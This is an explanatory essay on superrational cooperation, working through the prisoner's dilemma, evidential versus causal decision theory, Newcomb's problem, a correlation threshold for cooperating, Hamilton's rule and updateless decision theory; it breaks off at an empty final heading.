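# Superrational Cooperation Among Imperfectly Correlated Agents

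## Why one might cooperate with a copy of oneself

Superrationality is the idea that a person should cooperate with agents who reason as she does, because her own choice is evidence about theirs. Douglas Hofstadter, an artificial intelligence researcher and *Scientific American* columnist, introduced the word in 1983. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) explains that "super" has the same sense as in "superorganism", so it refers to reasoning that takes in a whole group, not to unusual cleverness. The idea belongs to both decision theory, the study of how a single agent should choose, and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Many specialists in both fields reject it. The arguments for and against it are clearest in a two-player game.

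### The prisoner's dilemma

Two accomplices sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge. Neither prisoner cares what happens to the other. Staying silent is called cooperating (with the accomplice), and confessing is called defecting.

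Any game with this ordering of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the ordering is T > R > P > S. T is the temptation, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator; R is the reward for mutual cooperation; P is the punishment for mutual defection; and S is the sucker's payoff, for cooperating against a defector. Defecting yields T instead of R if the other player cooperates, and P instead of S if the other player defects. Defecting is better in both cases, so it "dominates" cooperating, and a player can see this without knowing anything about the other player. Yet if both players follow this argument, each gets P when they could have had R.

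Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives two further arguments for defecting. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither player would gain by switching alone. Defecting also has a better worst-case outcome than cooperating. But he calls dominance the most powerful of the three arguments, and anyone defending cooperation has to answer it. The game is played only once, so players cannot be motivated to cooperate by the prospect of later reward or punishment.

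### Twenty players and a letter

For his column of June 1983, Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, wrote to twenty friends and asked each for a single letter, C or D, to serve as a move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. They were not to consult one another. If all twenty sent C, each would get $57; if all sent D, each would get $19; a lone defector would collect $95. (Fourteen of them defected.)

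Oesterheld simplifies the payoffs, which makes the arithmetic easier. Sending C adds $2 to every other player's payoff and nothing to the sender's, while sending D adds $5 to the sender's payoff and nothing to anyone else's. Each player cares only about her own payoff. This is a donation game, in which each player chooses between giving a benefit to others and keeping a smaller amount for herself. Here, she can give $2 to each of nineteen other players, $38 in total, or keep $5.

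| | The other 19 all cooperate | The other 19 all defect |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | 19 × $2 = $38 | $0 |
| **She defects** | 19 × $2 + $5 = $43 | $5 |

If k of the others cooperate, a cooperator gets 2k dollars and a defector gets 2k + 5, so defecting is worth $5 more whatever k is. (In Hofstadter's original, the advantage ranges from $19 when everyone else defects to $38 when everyone else cooperates.) Defecting therefore dominates, and twenty people who accept the dominance argument get $5 each instead of the $38 each they would have received if all had cooperated.

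### Playing against copies

Now suppose the other nineteen players are exact copies of the first. Each reads the same letter in an identical room and decides by the same process, having the same thoughts in the same order. No signal passes between the rooms. Suppose also that the process is deterministic, so the same starting point always leads to the same decision.

The dominance argument still applies after this change, since D pays $5 more for any fixed set of answers from the other nineteen. But two of the four outcomes in the table are now impossible. A player can earn $43 or nothing only by choosing differently from her copies, and their reasoning always ends in the same choice as hers. She will therefore get $38 if she chooses C and $5 if she chooses D.

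Whether this gives her a reason to cooperate depends on how she ought to weigh probabilities when she compares her options, and there are two main views. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. She asks how likely the others are to cooperate given that she cooperates, and how likely given that she defects. Write p for the first probability and q for the second, taking them to be the same for each of the nineteen. Then

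- cooperating has an expected value of 38p dollars;
- defecting has an expected value of 5 + 38q dollars.

Against exact copies p is 1 and q is 0, so the comparison is $38 against $5, and a follower of EDT cooperates.

According to causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act with the best expected effects and ignore what the act merely indicates. Her letter has no effect on the other letters, so whatever probability r she assigns to the others cooperating, she must use the same r to evaluate both acts. Cooperating is then worth 38r and defecting 38r + 5. Defecting is again better by $5, so a follower of CDT defects even against copies, and even when she fully expects them to defect as well.

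These probabilities are the degrees of belief of someone who has not yet decided. Oesterheld points out that "correlation" would be misleading if read as a statistic. If two agents always made the same move, the record would show no correlation, because neither agent's move would ever vary. Their choices are correlated in the relevant sense if learning one would change a reasonable person's expectation about the other.

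### What each side can say

The causalist's case is strongest when the other players have already answered. If their nineteen answers are sealed in envelopes, a friend who had read them and wanted the player to have as much money as possible would tell her to send D, whatever the answers were. She knows before deciding that every well-informed friend would give this advice, so ignoring it seems perverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with a psychological twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does nothing to bring it about.

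An evidentialist can reply that twenty identical evidentialists would each leave the game with $38, while twenty identical causalists would each leave with only $5. Causalists usually answer that some situations reward irrational people, and that doing well in such a situation does not make a choice wise. This answer is less convincing here than in stories where a powerful being hands out the prizes, because the $38 comes entirely from the players' own decisions. It still has some force, because each cooperator gets her $38 from what the others did, and by the causalist's reckoning she would have had $43 if she had defected.

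The two sides' real disagreement is over that last claim. The evidentialist denies that the $43 was ever available, because deterministic copies in the same situation cannot choose differently from one another. The causalist accepts this but thinks it is irrelevant. For the causalist, asking what she would have got by defecting means holding the other letters fixed and varying only hers, and we can ask this even though the variation will never occur. Neither side can prove to the other that its reading of the question is right without assuming that it is.

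Leslie (1991) argues against causalists by imagining a universe whose two halves are exactly alike. If he throws a stone at a bird in his half, his double throws one too, and a bird dies in each. He calls this "quasi-causing" the second death. He concedes that it is not true causation but argues that it is just as good for making sure that something gets done. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a more general argument for EDT, which is that a defender of CDT must hold the odd view that rational agents sometimes knowingly choose the less desirable of two acts.

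The two camps agree about one case. Suppose a follower of CDT learns on Monday that someone will copy her overnight and make her play against the copies on Tuesday. Her resolutions on Monday will affect all the players, because they will all inherit her state of mind. Oesterheld notes that under CDT she should therefore bind herself to cooperate if she can. But this argument covers only copies made after the resolution, so it gives her no reason to cooperate with a copy that already exists or with an agent who resembles her for some other reason.

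### Newcomb's problem

The same disagreement appeared earlier in a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already guessed her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. By dominance she should take both boxes, since the transparent one adds $1,000 whatever the opaque one contains. But the opaque box nearly always contains the million for people who take it alone and is nearly always empty for people who take both.

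Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are the same problem. In his version of the dilemma, each of two prisoners chooses whether to take a visible thousand dollars, and if one declines it, the other receives a million. Each prisoner therefore gets a million if and only if his partner leaves the thousand alone. In Newcomb's problem, the player gets a million if and only if the predictor foresees that he will leave the thousand alone. Lewis argues that this difference is inessential. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, provided the money depends on some process that could have been used to make one. The best such process, he says, is to build a replica of the person, put it in the same predicament and watch what it does.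 The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

Some philosophers dispute that the prisoner's dilemma exactly matches Newcomb's problem. If Lewis is right that it does, EDT and CDT can disagree in prisoner's dilemmas, which are much more common than Newcomb's boxes. The disagreement doesn't require an infallible predictor or an atom-by-atom duplicate. When the stakes are right, the theories can conflict even if a replica's choice is only slightly better than chance as a guide to the original's.

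Lewis sided with the causalists. He thought it rational to take the thousand no matter how alike the prisoners were or how sure they were of deciding alike, because a prisoner's own choice has no effect on whether he gets the million. Leslie complains that Lewis does not accept the conclusion his own points support. Philosophers remain divided. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers took both boxes and 31.2% took one.

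### Hofstadter's own argument

Hofstadter's players were his friends, not copies of one another, and he hoped their shared rationality would tie their answers together. If reasoning alone dictates how to answer his letter, he argued, then every rational player will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. So either all rational players choose C or all of them choose D. A player who sees this will prefer C, because she gets $57 if everyone chooses C and $19 if everyone chooses D.

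He answered the charge that this amounts to believing in voodoo by saying that the players don't influence each other, any more than one child's long division affects another's. If a child finds a mistake and changes 49 to 39, she will also change her mind about what the other children wrote, but her correction doesn't alter their papers.

The reasoning predates the column, and Howard traces it to Anatol Rapoport in 1966 and Lawrence Davis in 1977. It has two steps, and a critic can accept one without the other. The first is that rational players in the same position will all give the same answer. A causalist can agree, and add that the answer is D. The second step goes from "we shall all answer alike" to "so I should give the answer that is best if we all give it". This is the evidentialist's way of comparing options, and the analogy with arithmetic does not support it, because people work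 out 507 ÷ 13 without considering which answer would be best for everyone to give.

The first step also has a difficulty, because the players must know that all of them are rational, and know that the others know it, before anyone has settled what rationality requires in this game. Howard makes this point about game theory in general, where the assumption that players are rational has no definite meaning until someone defines "rational".

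An argument from similarity avoids that difficulty. It requires only that the players reach their decisions through similar processes, whether or not those processes are rational. Lewis remarks that two people may be alike because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality, which for an evidentialist would support cooperation just as well as shared rationality. Oesterheld prefers this version, partly because real players have no trustworthy organiser to assure them that everyone is rational. He treats common rationality as the special case in which the correlation is perfect. Similarity also comes in degrees, which makes the argument more useful for studying players who are not copies.

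### From copies to strangers

A near-copy differs from the original in ways that may or may not affect the decision. Forgetting a childhood memory, being better at basketball or receiving the letter in a different typeface should not affect whether it sends C or D. Howard gives a purer example with computer programs that differ everywhere except in the subroutine they use for the prisoner's dilemma. These programs are plainly distinct players and still make the same move, which answers the complaint that copies are really one individual and have no game to play. Suppose that each of nineteen near-copies matches the original's choice with a probability of 95%. To an evidentialist, cooperating is then worth 38 × 0.95 = $36.10 and defecting 5 + 38 × 0.05 = $6.90, close to the $38 and $5 they would be worth with exact copies.

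A like-minded stranger is a harder case. She has met the same arguments as the player and takes them seriously, but she grew up elsewhere and has other habits of thought, so their choices have some causes in common and many that differ. Oesterheld, who defends superrationality, says that even if he received a letter like Hofstadter's, he would not think his own decision determined the others' with anything near certainty. Suppose the player thinks each stranger is 60% likely to cooperate if the player cooperates and 40% likely if the player defects. The expected values are now $22.80 for cooperating and $20.20 for defecting. Cooperating is still better, but defecting would be better if the player thought the strangers resembled her slightly less.

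The last case is the unrelated agent, who tosses a coin or decides on grounds that have nothing to do with the player's. The player's choice is no evidence about the agent's, so the agent is equally likely to cooperate whether the player cooperates or defects. The evidentialist's calculation is then the same as the causalist's, and both defect. They also agree in a game against nineteen such agents.

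Most of the agents anyone could help are probably closer to unrelated players than to exact copies, and a real population will be a mixture. Suppose three of the nineteen other players are exact copies and sixteen are unrelated. An evidentialist expects $6 from the copies if she cooperates and nothing from them if she defects. Her choice doesn't affect what she expects from the other sixteen, so she expects to end up $1 better off by cooperating. With two copies and seventeen unrelated players, she expects to end up $1 worse off. In both games, most of what she gives away goes to people whose choices have no connection with hers.

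The following sections rely on the assumption, which Lewis rejects, that evidence of this kind can be a reason to act. They cover when this evidence is strong enough to justify cooperating if most of the other agents are not copies of oneself or even similar.

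## How much correlation two agents need

With only two players, an evidentialist can work out exactly how strong the evidence must be for cooperation to pay. Take a donation game with a benefit b to give and a smaller amount c to keep. Write P(C | C) and P(C | D) for the probabilities that the other agent cooperates given that she cooperates and given that she defects (p and q in the game against copies). Then

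- cooperating has an expected value of P(C | C) × b;
- defecting has an expected value of P(C | D) × b + c.

Oesterheld sets the first above the second and solves for b. Collecting the terms in b gives [P(C | C) − P(C | D)] × b > c. The quantity in square brackets is the conditional difference, Δ. It is the amount by which the other agent's cooperation becomes likelier, in her estimation, when she supposes that she will cooperate instead of defecting. Cooperation therefore pays when

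b > c / Δ.

Against an exact copy, Δ is 1, so the condition is just b > c, which holds in every donation game. Against an unrelated agent, Δ is 0, and no benefit is large enough to justify cooperating. If she thinks the other agent tends to do the opposite of what she does, Δ is negative, so cooperating is evidence that the other agent will defect, and she still gives up c.

Oesterheld gives the example of two agents who are each 80% likely to do whatever the other does. P(C | C) is then 0.8, P(C | D) is 0.2 and Δ is 0.6, so b must exceed 5/3 of c. If one agent could keep $3, her gift would have to be worth more than $5 to the other agent. If the gift is worth $6, her expected payoff is $4.80 from cooperating and $4.20 from defecting. If it is worth $4, she expects $3.20 from cooperating and $3.80 from defecting.

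The required benefit grows slowly at first as the match gets worse, and then very fast:

| Chance that the other agent matches her, whatever she does | Δ | b must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | c |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.67c |
| 60% | 0.2 | 5c |
| 55% | 0.1 | 10c |
| 50.5% | 0.01 | 100c |
| 50.05% | 0.001 | 1,000c |

Small errors in estimating the chance of a match matter a great deal near the bottom of the table. Hardly anyone could tell whether a stranger is 55% or 50.5% likely to match her, yet the required benefit is ten times as large at 50.5% as at 55%.

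Only the difference between the two probabilities matters. Suppose a kindly neighbour is 95% likely to cooperate if she cooperates and 90% likely to if she defects. Δ is 0.05, so she should defect unless her gift is worth more than twenty times what it costs her. She has a much better reason to cooperate with a surly neighbour who is 30% likely to cooperate if she cooperates and certain to defect if she defects, because Δ is then 0.3.

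A high rate of agreement isn't enough either. Two agents who each defect 95% of the time, for unconnected reasons, will make the same move in about 90% of their games. But neither agent's choice is evidence about the other's, so Δ is 0 and both should defect.

### An earlier form of the rule

Lewis had found the same threshold in 1979 for his game with a thousand dollars to take and a million to give. He averaged the agent's degrees of belief that the replica will match him given that he takes the thousand and given that he declines it. Lewis showed that declining has the higher expected value if and only if this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The average equals (1 + Δ)/2 and r equals c/b, so the condition simplifies to Δ > c/b, which is Oesterheld's rule rearranged.

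With these sums, the average only has to exceed 0.5005, as in the last row of the table. Lewis allows that the true figure may be a little higher, since a million dollars may be worth less to someone than a thousand times the value of a thousand dollars. Below the threshold, EDT and CDT agree that a prisoner should take the thousand. A pair of prisoners can fall below it because they are unlike, because both tend to choose at random, or because the amount each can take is too large a fraction of what each could give the other.

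Lewis's example requires little correlation because the gift is worth a thousand times its cost, and few real favours have such a high ratio. If a favour is worth two or three times what the giver gives up, Δ has to exceed a half or a third. That means a match of better than 75% or 67%, which is a lot to assume about a stranger.

### Δ and the correlation coefficient

The usual statistical measure of correlation is the Pearson coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Δ is closely related to it. Score each agent's choice as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and let x and y be the probabilities, before either has decided, that she and the other agent will cooperate. The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both cooperate minus xy. Both cooperate with probability x × P(C | C), and y is x × P(C | C) + (1 − x) × P(C | D). Substituting these gives a covariance of x(1 − x)Δ. The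 variance of her own score is x(1 − x), so

Δ = covariance of the two choices / variance of her choice.

The Pearson coefficient has the same covariance in its numerator, but divides it by the product of the two standard deviations, √[x(1 − x)] × √[y(1 − y)]. When both agents are equally likely to cooperate (x = y), that product is the variance of her choice, so the coefficient equals Δ.

When two agents are not equally likely to cooperate, the Pearson coefficient and Δ can lead to different decisions. Suppose one agent is 50% likely to cooperate, and the other cooperates with a probability of 20% if she does and never if she doesn't. The Pearson coefficient is 0.33, but Δ, the difference between those two probabilities, is 0.2. If b is four times c, the threshold for cooperating is 0.25. Cooperating is worth only 0.8c to her, while defecting is worth c, so she would be wrong to cooperate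 because the Pearson coefficient is above the threshold.

Δ can also differ between the two agents in a single game. In the same example, the other agent cooperates only when she does, so she is certain to cooperate if it cooperates and 44% likely to if it defects. Its Δ is therefore 0.56, well over the threshold, so the same probabilities imply that it should cooperate and she should defect. Oesterheld avoids this complication by considering two very similar agents.

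If she has already settled what to do, x is 0 or 1, her choice has no variance and the fraction becomes 0/0.

### An agent who may be a copy

Most people would find it hard to say how likely a stranger is to cooperate given each of their own choices. It may be easier to estimate the chance that the stranger's decision is really the same decision as theirs. An *Appendix* to an online essay on superrational cooperation models the problem this way, with players called Alice and Bob. With probability α their decisions are "entangled", and Bob does whatever Alice does, as a copy would. Otherwise his choice is independent of hers, and he cooperates with some baseline probability Γ. So

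- P(C | C) = α + (1 − α)Γ;
- P(C | D) = (1 − α)Γ.

Subtracting the second from the first gives α, so Δ is the probability that Bob is a copy. In a donation game, Alice should cooperate when that probability exceeds c/b.

Alice doesn't need to know how Bob would behave if he isn't her copy. Suppose there is a 25% chance that he is a copy, his gift would be worth $5 to her, and she can keep $1 by defecting. If an independent Bob would cooperate 40% of the time, cooperating is worth $2.75 to her and defecting $2.50. If he would cooperate 90% of the time, the figures are about $4.63 and $4.38. Alice expects more money in the second case, but cooperating is worth 25 cents more than defecting in both.

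The *Appendix* treats entanglement over a single decision as all or nothing, but notes that being unsure of full entanglement is mathematically equivalent to believing in partial entanglement. For example, Oesterheld's agents who match 80% of the time are in the same position as agents who have a 60% chance of facing a copy and a 40% chance of facing someone who tosses a coin, since 0.6 plus half of 0.4 is 0.8. Any pair of conditional probabilities with a positive Δ can be split this way. The equivalence is useful for calculation, but it doesn't show that a partly similar stranger is a copy, or that there is any fact about which strangers are copies.

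The model also assumes that Alice's choice gives her no evidence about whether Bob is a copy. If she took her cooperation as evidence that he was, P(C | C) would be higher than the formula gives, and Δ would no longer equal α.

### When the payoffs do not simply add

The rule b > c/Δ holds because, in the donation game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, whatever the other player does. Many prisoner's dilemmas lack this feature, and in those Δ alone doesn't determine whether to cooperate.

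Hofstadter's original game is one of them. His payoffs of $95, $57 and $19 are what a player collects from nineteen pairings worth $5, $3 and $1 each. In a single pairing, then, a lone defector gets 5, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Now compare two opponents with the same Δ of 0.45:

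| | Opponent who usually cooperates | Opponent who usually defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance it cooperates if she cooperates** | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Chance it cooperates if she defects** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **Value of cooperating** | 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
| **Value of defecting** | 5 × 0.45 + 1 × 0.55 = 2.8 | 5 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95 = 1.2 |

She should defect against the opponent who usually cooperates and cooperate with the one who usually defects. Defecting works best when the other player cooperates, and the first opponent will quite often cooperate even if she defects.

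In the notation T > R > P > S for the four payoffs, the general condition for cooperating is

Δ(R − S) > (P − S) + P(C | D) × [(T − R) − (P − S)].

The expression in square brackets is the gain from defecting against a cooperator minus the gain from defecting against a defector. In a donation game these gains are equal, so the last term vanishes and the condition reduces to Δ > c/b. With Hofstadter's payoffs the difference is 1, and the condition is 3Δ > 1 + P(C | D). In some other dilemmas, defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. The last term is then negative, so the more likely the opponent is to cooperate even if the agent defects, the smaller the Δ that cooperation requires.

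The *Appendix* finds the same contrast in its copy model. When the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5, the payoffs are additive, and Alice should cooperate whenever α exceeds 1/3. With a temptation payoff of 5, she needs α > (Γ + 1)/(Γ + 3). This threshold rises from 1/3 when Γ = 0 (an independent Bob would always defect) to 1/2 when Γ = 1 (he would always cooperate). The *Appendix* credits Johannes Treutlein with suggesting that additive payoffs explain the difference, and gives an informal proof that Γ always drops out when payoffs are additive. When they aren't, Alice also has to estimate Γ, and the *Appendix* leaves open how she should do this.

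Oesterheld's simplified version of Hofstadter's game makes the arithmetic easier and removes the need to estimate how cooperative the other players are in general.

### Hamilton's rule

Biologists had a rule of the same form long before Oesterheld. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton proposed that natural selection favours a costly helpful behaviour when rb > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely the two are related. In *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, Allen (2025) gives the example of an animal that saves a close relative's life. The relative may carry the genes for the same behaviour and can pass them on.

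The resemblance to b > c/Δ has a mathematical basis. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, derives Hamilton's rule from the formula for expected value in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, a founding text of EDT. He had already connected Jeffrey's theory to evolution in a 1994 paper. If animals meet at random, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator, so a biologist can use the same probability for both, much as a causalist would. If like tends to meet like, the biologist needs two probabilities: P(C | C), the chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator, and P(C | D), the chance that a defector does. Skyrms shows that, with additive payoffs, cooperators then have more offspring than defectors when the benefit times (P(C | C) − P(C | D)) exceeds the cost.

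Skyrms reworks one of Hamilton's examples, in which a rare dominant gene causes siblings who carry it to cooperate, with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. A carrier's sibling has a half chance of carrying the gene, while a non-carrier's sibling almost never carries it. The difference between these probabilities is 1/2, so the expected benefit equals the cost and neither type has an advantage.

Evolutionary game theorists call the tendency of like to meet like assortment, and kinship is only one source of it. Theodore Bergstrom's *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2003) studies a population of individuals "hardwired" either to cooperate or to defect, in which the type with the higher payoff reproduces faster. His index of assortativity is the same difference between two probabilities. He calculates it for relatives who inherit their behaviour through genes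 or culture, and also studies players who choose partners by unreliable signs of their type. In a standard model of assortment, each individual meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. This is the copy model, with r in place of α and the population's share of cooperators in place of Γ.

One shortcut for applying Hamilton's rule is to add a partner's payoff, scaled down by r, to one's own. A superrational player might likewise weight another agent's payoff by Δ. This gives the right answer in a donation game, but Skyrms shows how it fails in other games. In one game between clones, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 and leaves the cooperator 1. Since r is 1, the shortcut adds the partner's whole payoff to one's own. Two cooperators then score 6 each and a mixed pair score 8 each,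 so defecting seems better when most others cooperate. But clones never form mixed pairs, so a cooperator always gets 3, which is more than the 2 a defector always gets.

Biologists also face payoffs that don't add. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* notes that Hamilton assumed additive costs and benefits, and calls this a significant restriction because social interactions are unlikely to be additive as a rule. Some theorists keep the formula rb > c by redefining b and c as regression coefficients. van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, accepts that this version always gets the direction of selection right, but argues that it can misdescribe what is going on because its supposedly constant costs and benefits may change with the population's make-up.

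He prefers to add a term for the effect that arises only when both partners cooperate, which gives Queller's rule. The weight on this term is r + (1 − r)s, where s is the share of cooperators. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1, a partner's cooperation raises it by 4, and mutual cooperation lowers it by a further 1. Queller's rule then gives r > (s + 1)/(s + 3), which is Alice's condition with s in place of Γ.

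### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The algebra is the same in both fields, but the probabilities mean different things. Hamilton's r is a fact about a population. A biologist can estimate it from family trees, or by counting how often cooperators and defectors meet cooperators, and the animals need not have beliefs about it. Δ is a difference between two degrees of belief, so two people facing the same stranger may reasonably have different values of Δ if they know different things about him, and either may revise their value before choosing.

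The success of Hamilton's rule does not settle the dispute between EDT and CDT. The rule compares the average results of two groups of animals, and natural selection works on those averages. A defender of CDT can accept this and still hold that any one cooperator would have done better by defecting against the partner it actually had.

A biologist can observe thousands of pairs, but someone playing a one-shot game against a stranger has no past games between them to count. She has to estimate Δ from what she knows about how each of them makes decisions.

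## Where the correlation comes from and what removes it

Δ depends more on the agents' grounds for a particular decision than on their general likeness. Two people can be alike in almost every way and still decide on unrelated grounds, or have little in common and decide on the same ones. Oesterheld gives the example of Anna, who hurts her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. Someone who saw this and later sees Bob hurt his left arm will expect him to bandage his left arm, because Anna's reason was to stop the bleeding. The observer would not conclude that people in general have become more likely to bandage things. If an agent acts only because of some reason X, she learns nothing from her act about agents who don't know or care about X.

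Superrationality is itself a reason of this kind. If a player sends C only because she accepts the argument from similarity, her choice is evidence about other people who have met that argument and might accept it. It is weak evidence about people who have never considered the argument and will choose from habit or kindness, or who have already rejected it. Oesterheld imagines a donation game against nineteen people who make fun of superrationality whenever they can, and thinks trying to cooperate superrationally with them would be fruitless. A few might send C out of generosity, but they would do so whatever the player sent.

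So the agents who correlate with her may be a small part of those who resemble her. A sister who has never heard of the argument could be a worse partner than a stranger who has spent a week thinking about it. Oesterheld supposes, for illustration, that 99.99% of agents do not correlate with us in this decision, and that each of the rest becomes one percentage point more likely to cooperate if we do. Δ for an agent picked at random is then 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. In a game with one agent picked this way, giving would make sense only if the recipient gained more than a million times what the giver lost.

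Two agents' choices may not correlate even if both accept superrationality. One could judge the correlation between them too weak and defect, while the other judges it strong enough and cooperates. Oesterheld calls an agent "superrational" if her decision correlates with one's own, and admits that this ignores differences between individual correlations.

### Learning from one's own choice

A player may have no idea how many of the people who have thought about the argument are convinced by it. Her own decision then gives her one piece of data. Statisticians often model this sort of ignorance with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. (This α is not the chance of facing a copy.) The parameters work like running tallies, with each new cooperator adding 1 to α and each new defector adding 1 to β. The expected share of cooperators is α/(α + β).

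If the player regards herself as one more draw from the same pool, her own choice changes the tally too. So

- P(C | C) = (α + 1)/(α + β + 1);
- P(C | D) = α/(α + β + 1).

Subtracting gives Δ = 1/(α + β + 1). The more she already knows about the others, the less her own choice reveals:

| α and β | Chance another agent cooperates if she does | Chance if she defects | Δ | b must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
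| 1 and 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3c |
| 5 and 5 | 6/11 | 5/11 | 1/11 | 11c |
| 33 and 66 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 100c |
| 333 and 666 | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.001 | 1,000c |

The first row is the uniform prior, under which she considers every share of cooperators, from none to all, equally likely. Only the sum of α and β affects Δ, so someone with good evidence that nine-tenths of the others cooperate learns as little from her own choice as someone with equally good evidence that nine-tenths defect.

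In the game with nineteen other players, her cooperation is worth 38Δ dollars to her as evidence, compared with the $5 she could keep by defecting. If she starts from a uniform prior and sees the answers of four earlier players, Δ is 1/7 and her cooperation is worth $5.43, so she still has reason to cooperate. If she sees a fifth answer, Δ falls to 1/8 and her cooperation is worth only $4.75, so she should defect, even if all five earlier players cooperated.

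The model makes the strong assumption that a player's own choice counts for exactly as much as a stranger's. A player who thinks her reasoning is unusual should give her own choice less weight. The model also leaves out any closer tie between her and a particular player. If there is a 25% chance that a particular player is her copy, Δ for that player is at least 0.25 however many strangers she has studied, because she can't learn what her copy will do from how often strangers cooperate.

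### The postal worker

A player can lose both sorts of evidence if she learns a prediction about the specific people she is playing against. In Oesterheld's story of the devious postal worker, the players all live in one area and answer by postcard. The local postal workers have read these postcards for years and can predict the answers almost perfectly, even those of first-time players. When a player hands over a card marked C, the postal worker congratulates her on her nobility, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect, and returns the card with a pen so that she can change her answer.

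If she trusts him, she expects $2 from the one cooperator whatever she does. Cooperating is worth $2 and defecting $7, so EDT and CDT both recommend that she change her answer to defect. She would also have defected if he had told her that all nineteen would cooperate, because cooperating would then have been worth $38 and defecting $43.

Afterwards she may realise that he gave every player a similar message, and that they all reasoned as she did. Each player had good reason to use the information, but the group would have been better off without it. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

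A less reliable informant reduces the correlation by less. Suppose two agents match 80% of the time, so Δ is 0.6, and an informant tells the first which choice to expect from the second, with the same accuracy whatever that choice is. If the informant is right 90% of the time and predicts defection, the second agent is 31% likely to cooperate if the first cooperates and 3% likely if the first defects, so Δ falls to 0.28. If the informant is right 99% of the time, the same prediction lowers Δ to 0.04. A player who knows her opponent's habits well is in a similar position, which is one reason superrationality offers so little among friends and colleagues.

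### Acting as though one had not heard

Before she walked to the post office, the player would have liked everyone to commit to sending C whatever the postal worker said. His pessimistic predictions could not then have been self-fulfilling. Oesterheld argues that she should act on the policy she would have chosen then, even if she never committed to it. Decision theorists call this being updateless. An updateless agent still reacts to information, but she follows the policy that would have looked best before she received it.

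The puzzle of counterfactual mugging isolates the idea. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). After tails, paying just costs her $100, but an updateless player still pays because she follows the policy that was best before the toss.

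By the same reasoning, she would leave the C on her postcard. But this can only work if her choice of policy was good evidence about the other players' policies to begin with. Updatelessness preserves a correlation that information would otherwise destroy, but it can't create one. If the other nineteen players had never heard of updatelessness, she would give up $5 and get nothing in return.

She loses money even when the others resemble her. If most of them were following the cooperative policy, an accurate postal worker would hardly ever say that 18 will defect. So when he says it, she has strong evidence that they are not following it, and she must give up $5 for a possibility she now considers very unlikely.

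In a higher-stakes case from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019), an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has left a note saying she predicted the agent would take the right box, and so put the bomb in the left. The predictor would have left out the bomb if she had predicted the agent would take the left box. The policy of taking the left box saves $100 in nearly every case, so an updateless agent takes it and burns to death. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory should respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that an agent who knows the payoff of each act for certain should choose the act with the highest payoff.

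In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend the updateless choice with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the larger box only if she expects the player to leave the thousand dollars behind if both boxes are full. Followers of EDT and CDT would take both, so they almost always find the larger box empty. A follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a rational agent should expect to be worse off from learning more.

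Both sides can agree about how often each kind of agent gets rich but disagree about whether that is relevant to someone already looking at the bomb. Oesterheld's case rests on what that person would have committed herself to, and he calls the alternative justifications "more complicated, non-obvious and not well-established". His argument is a good reason to make commitments early, but it is less obvious why someone who made none should be bound now by a commitment she merely would have made.

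### Knowing one's own motives

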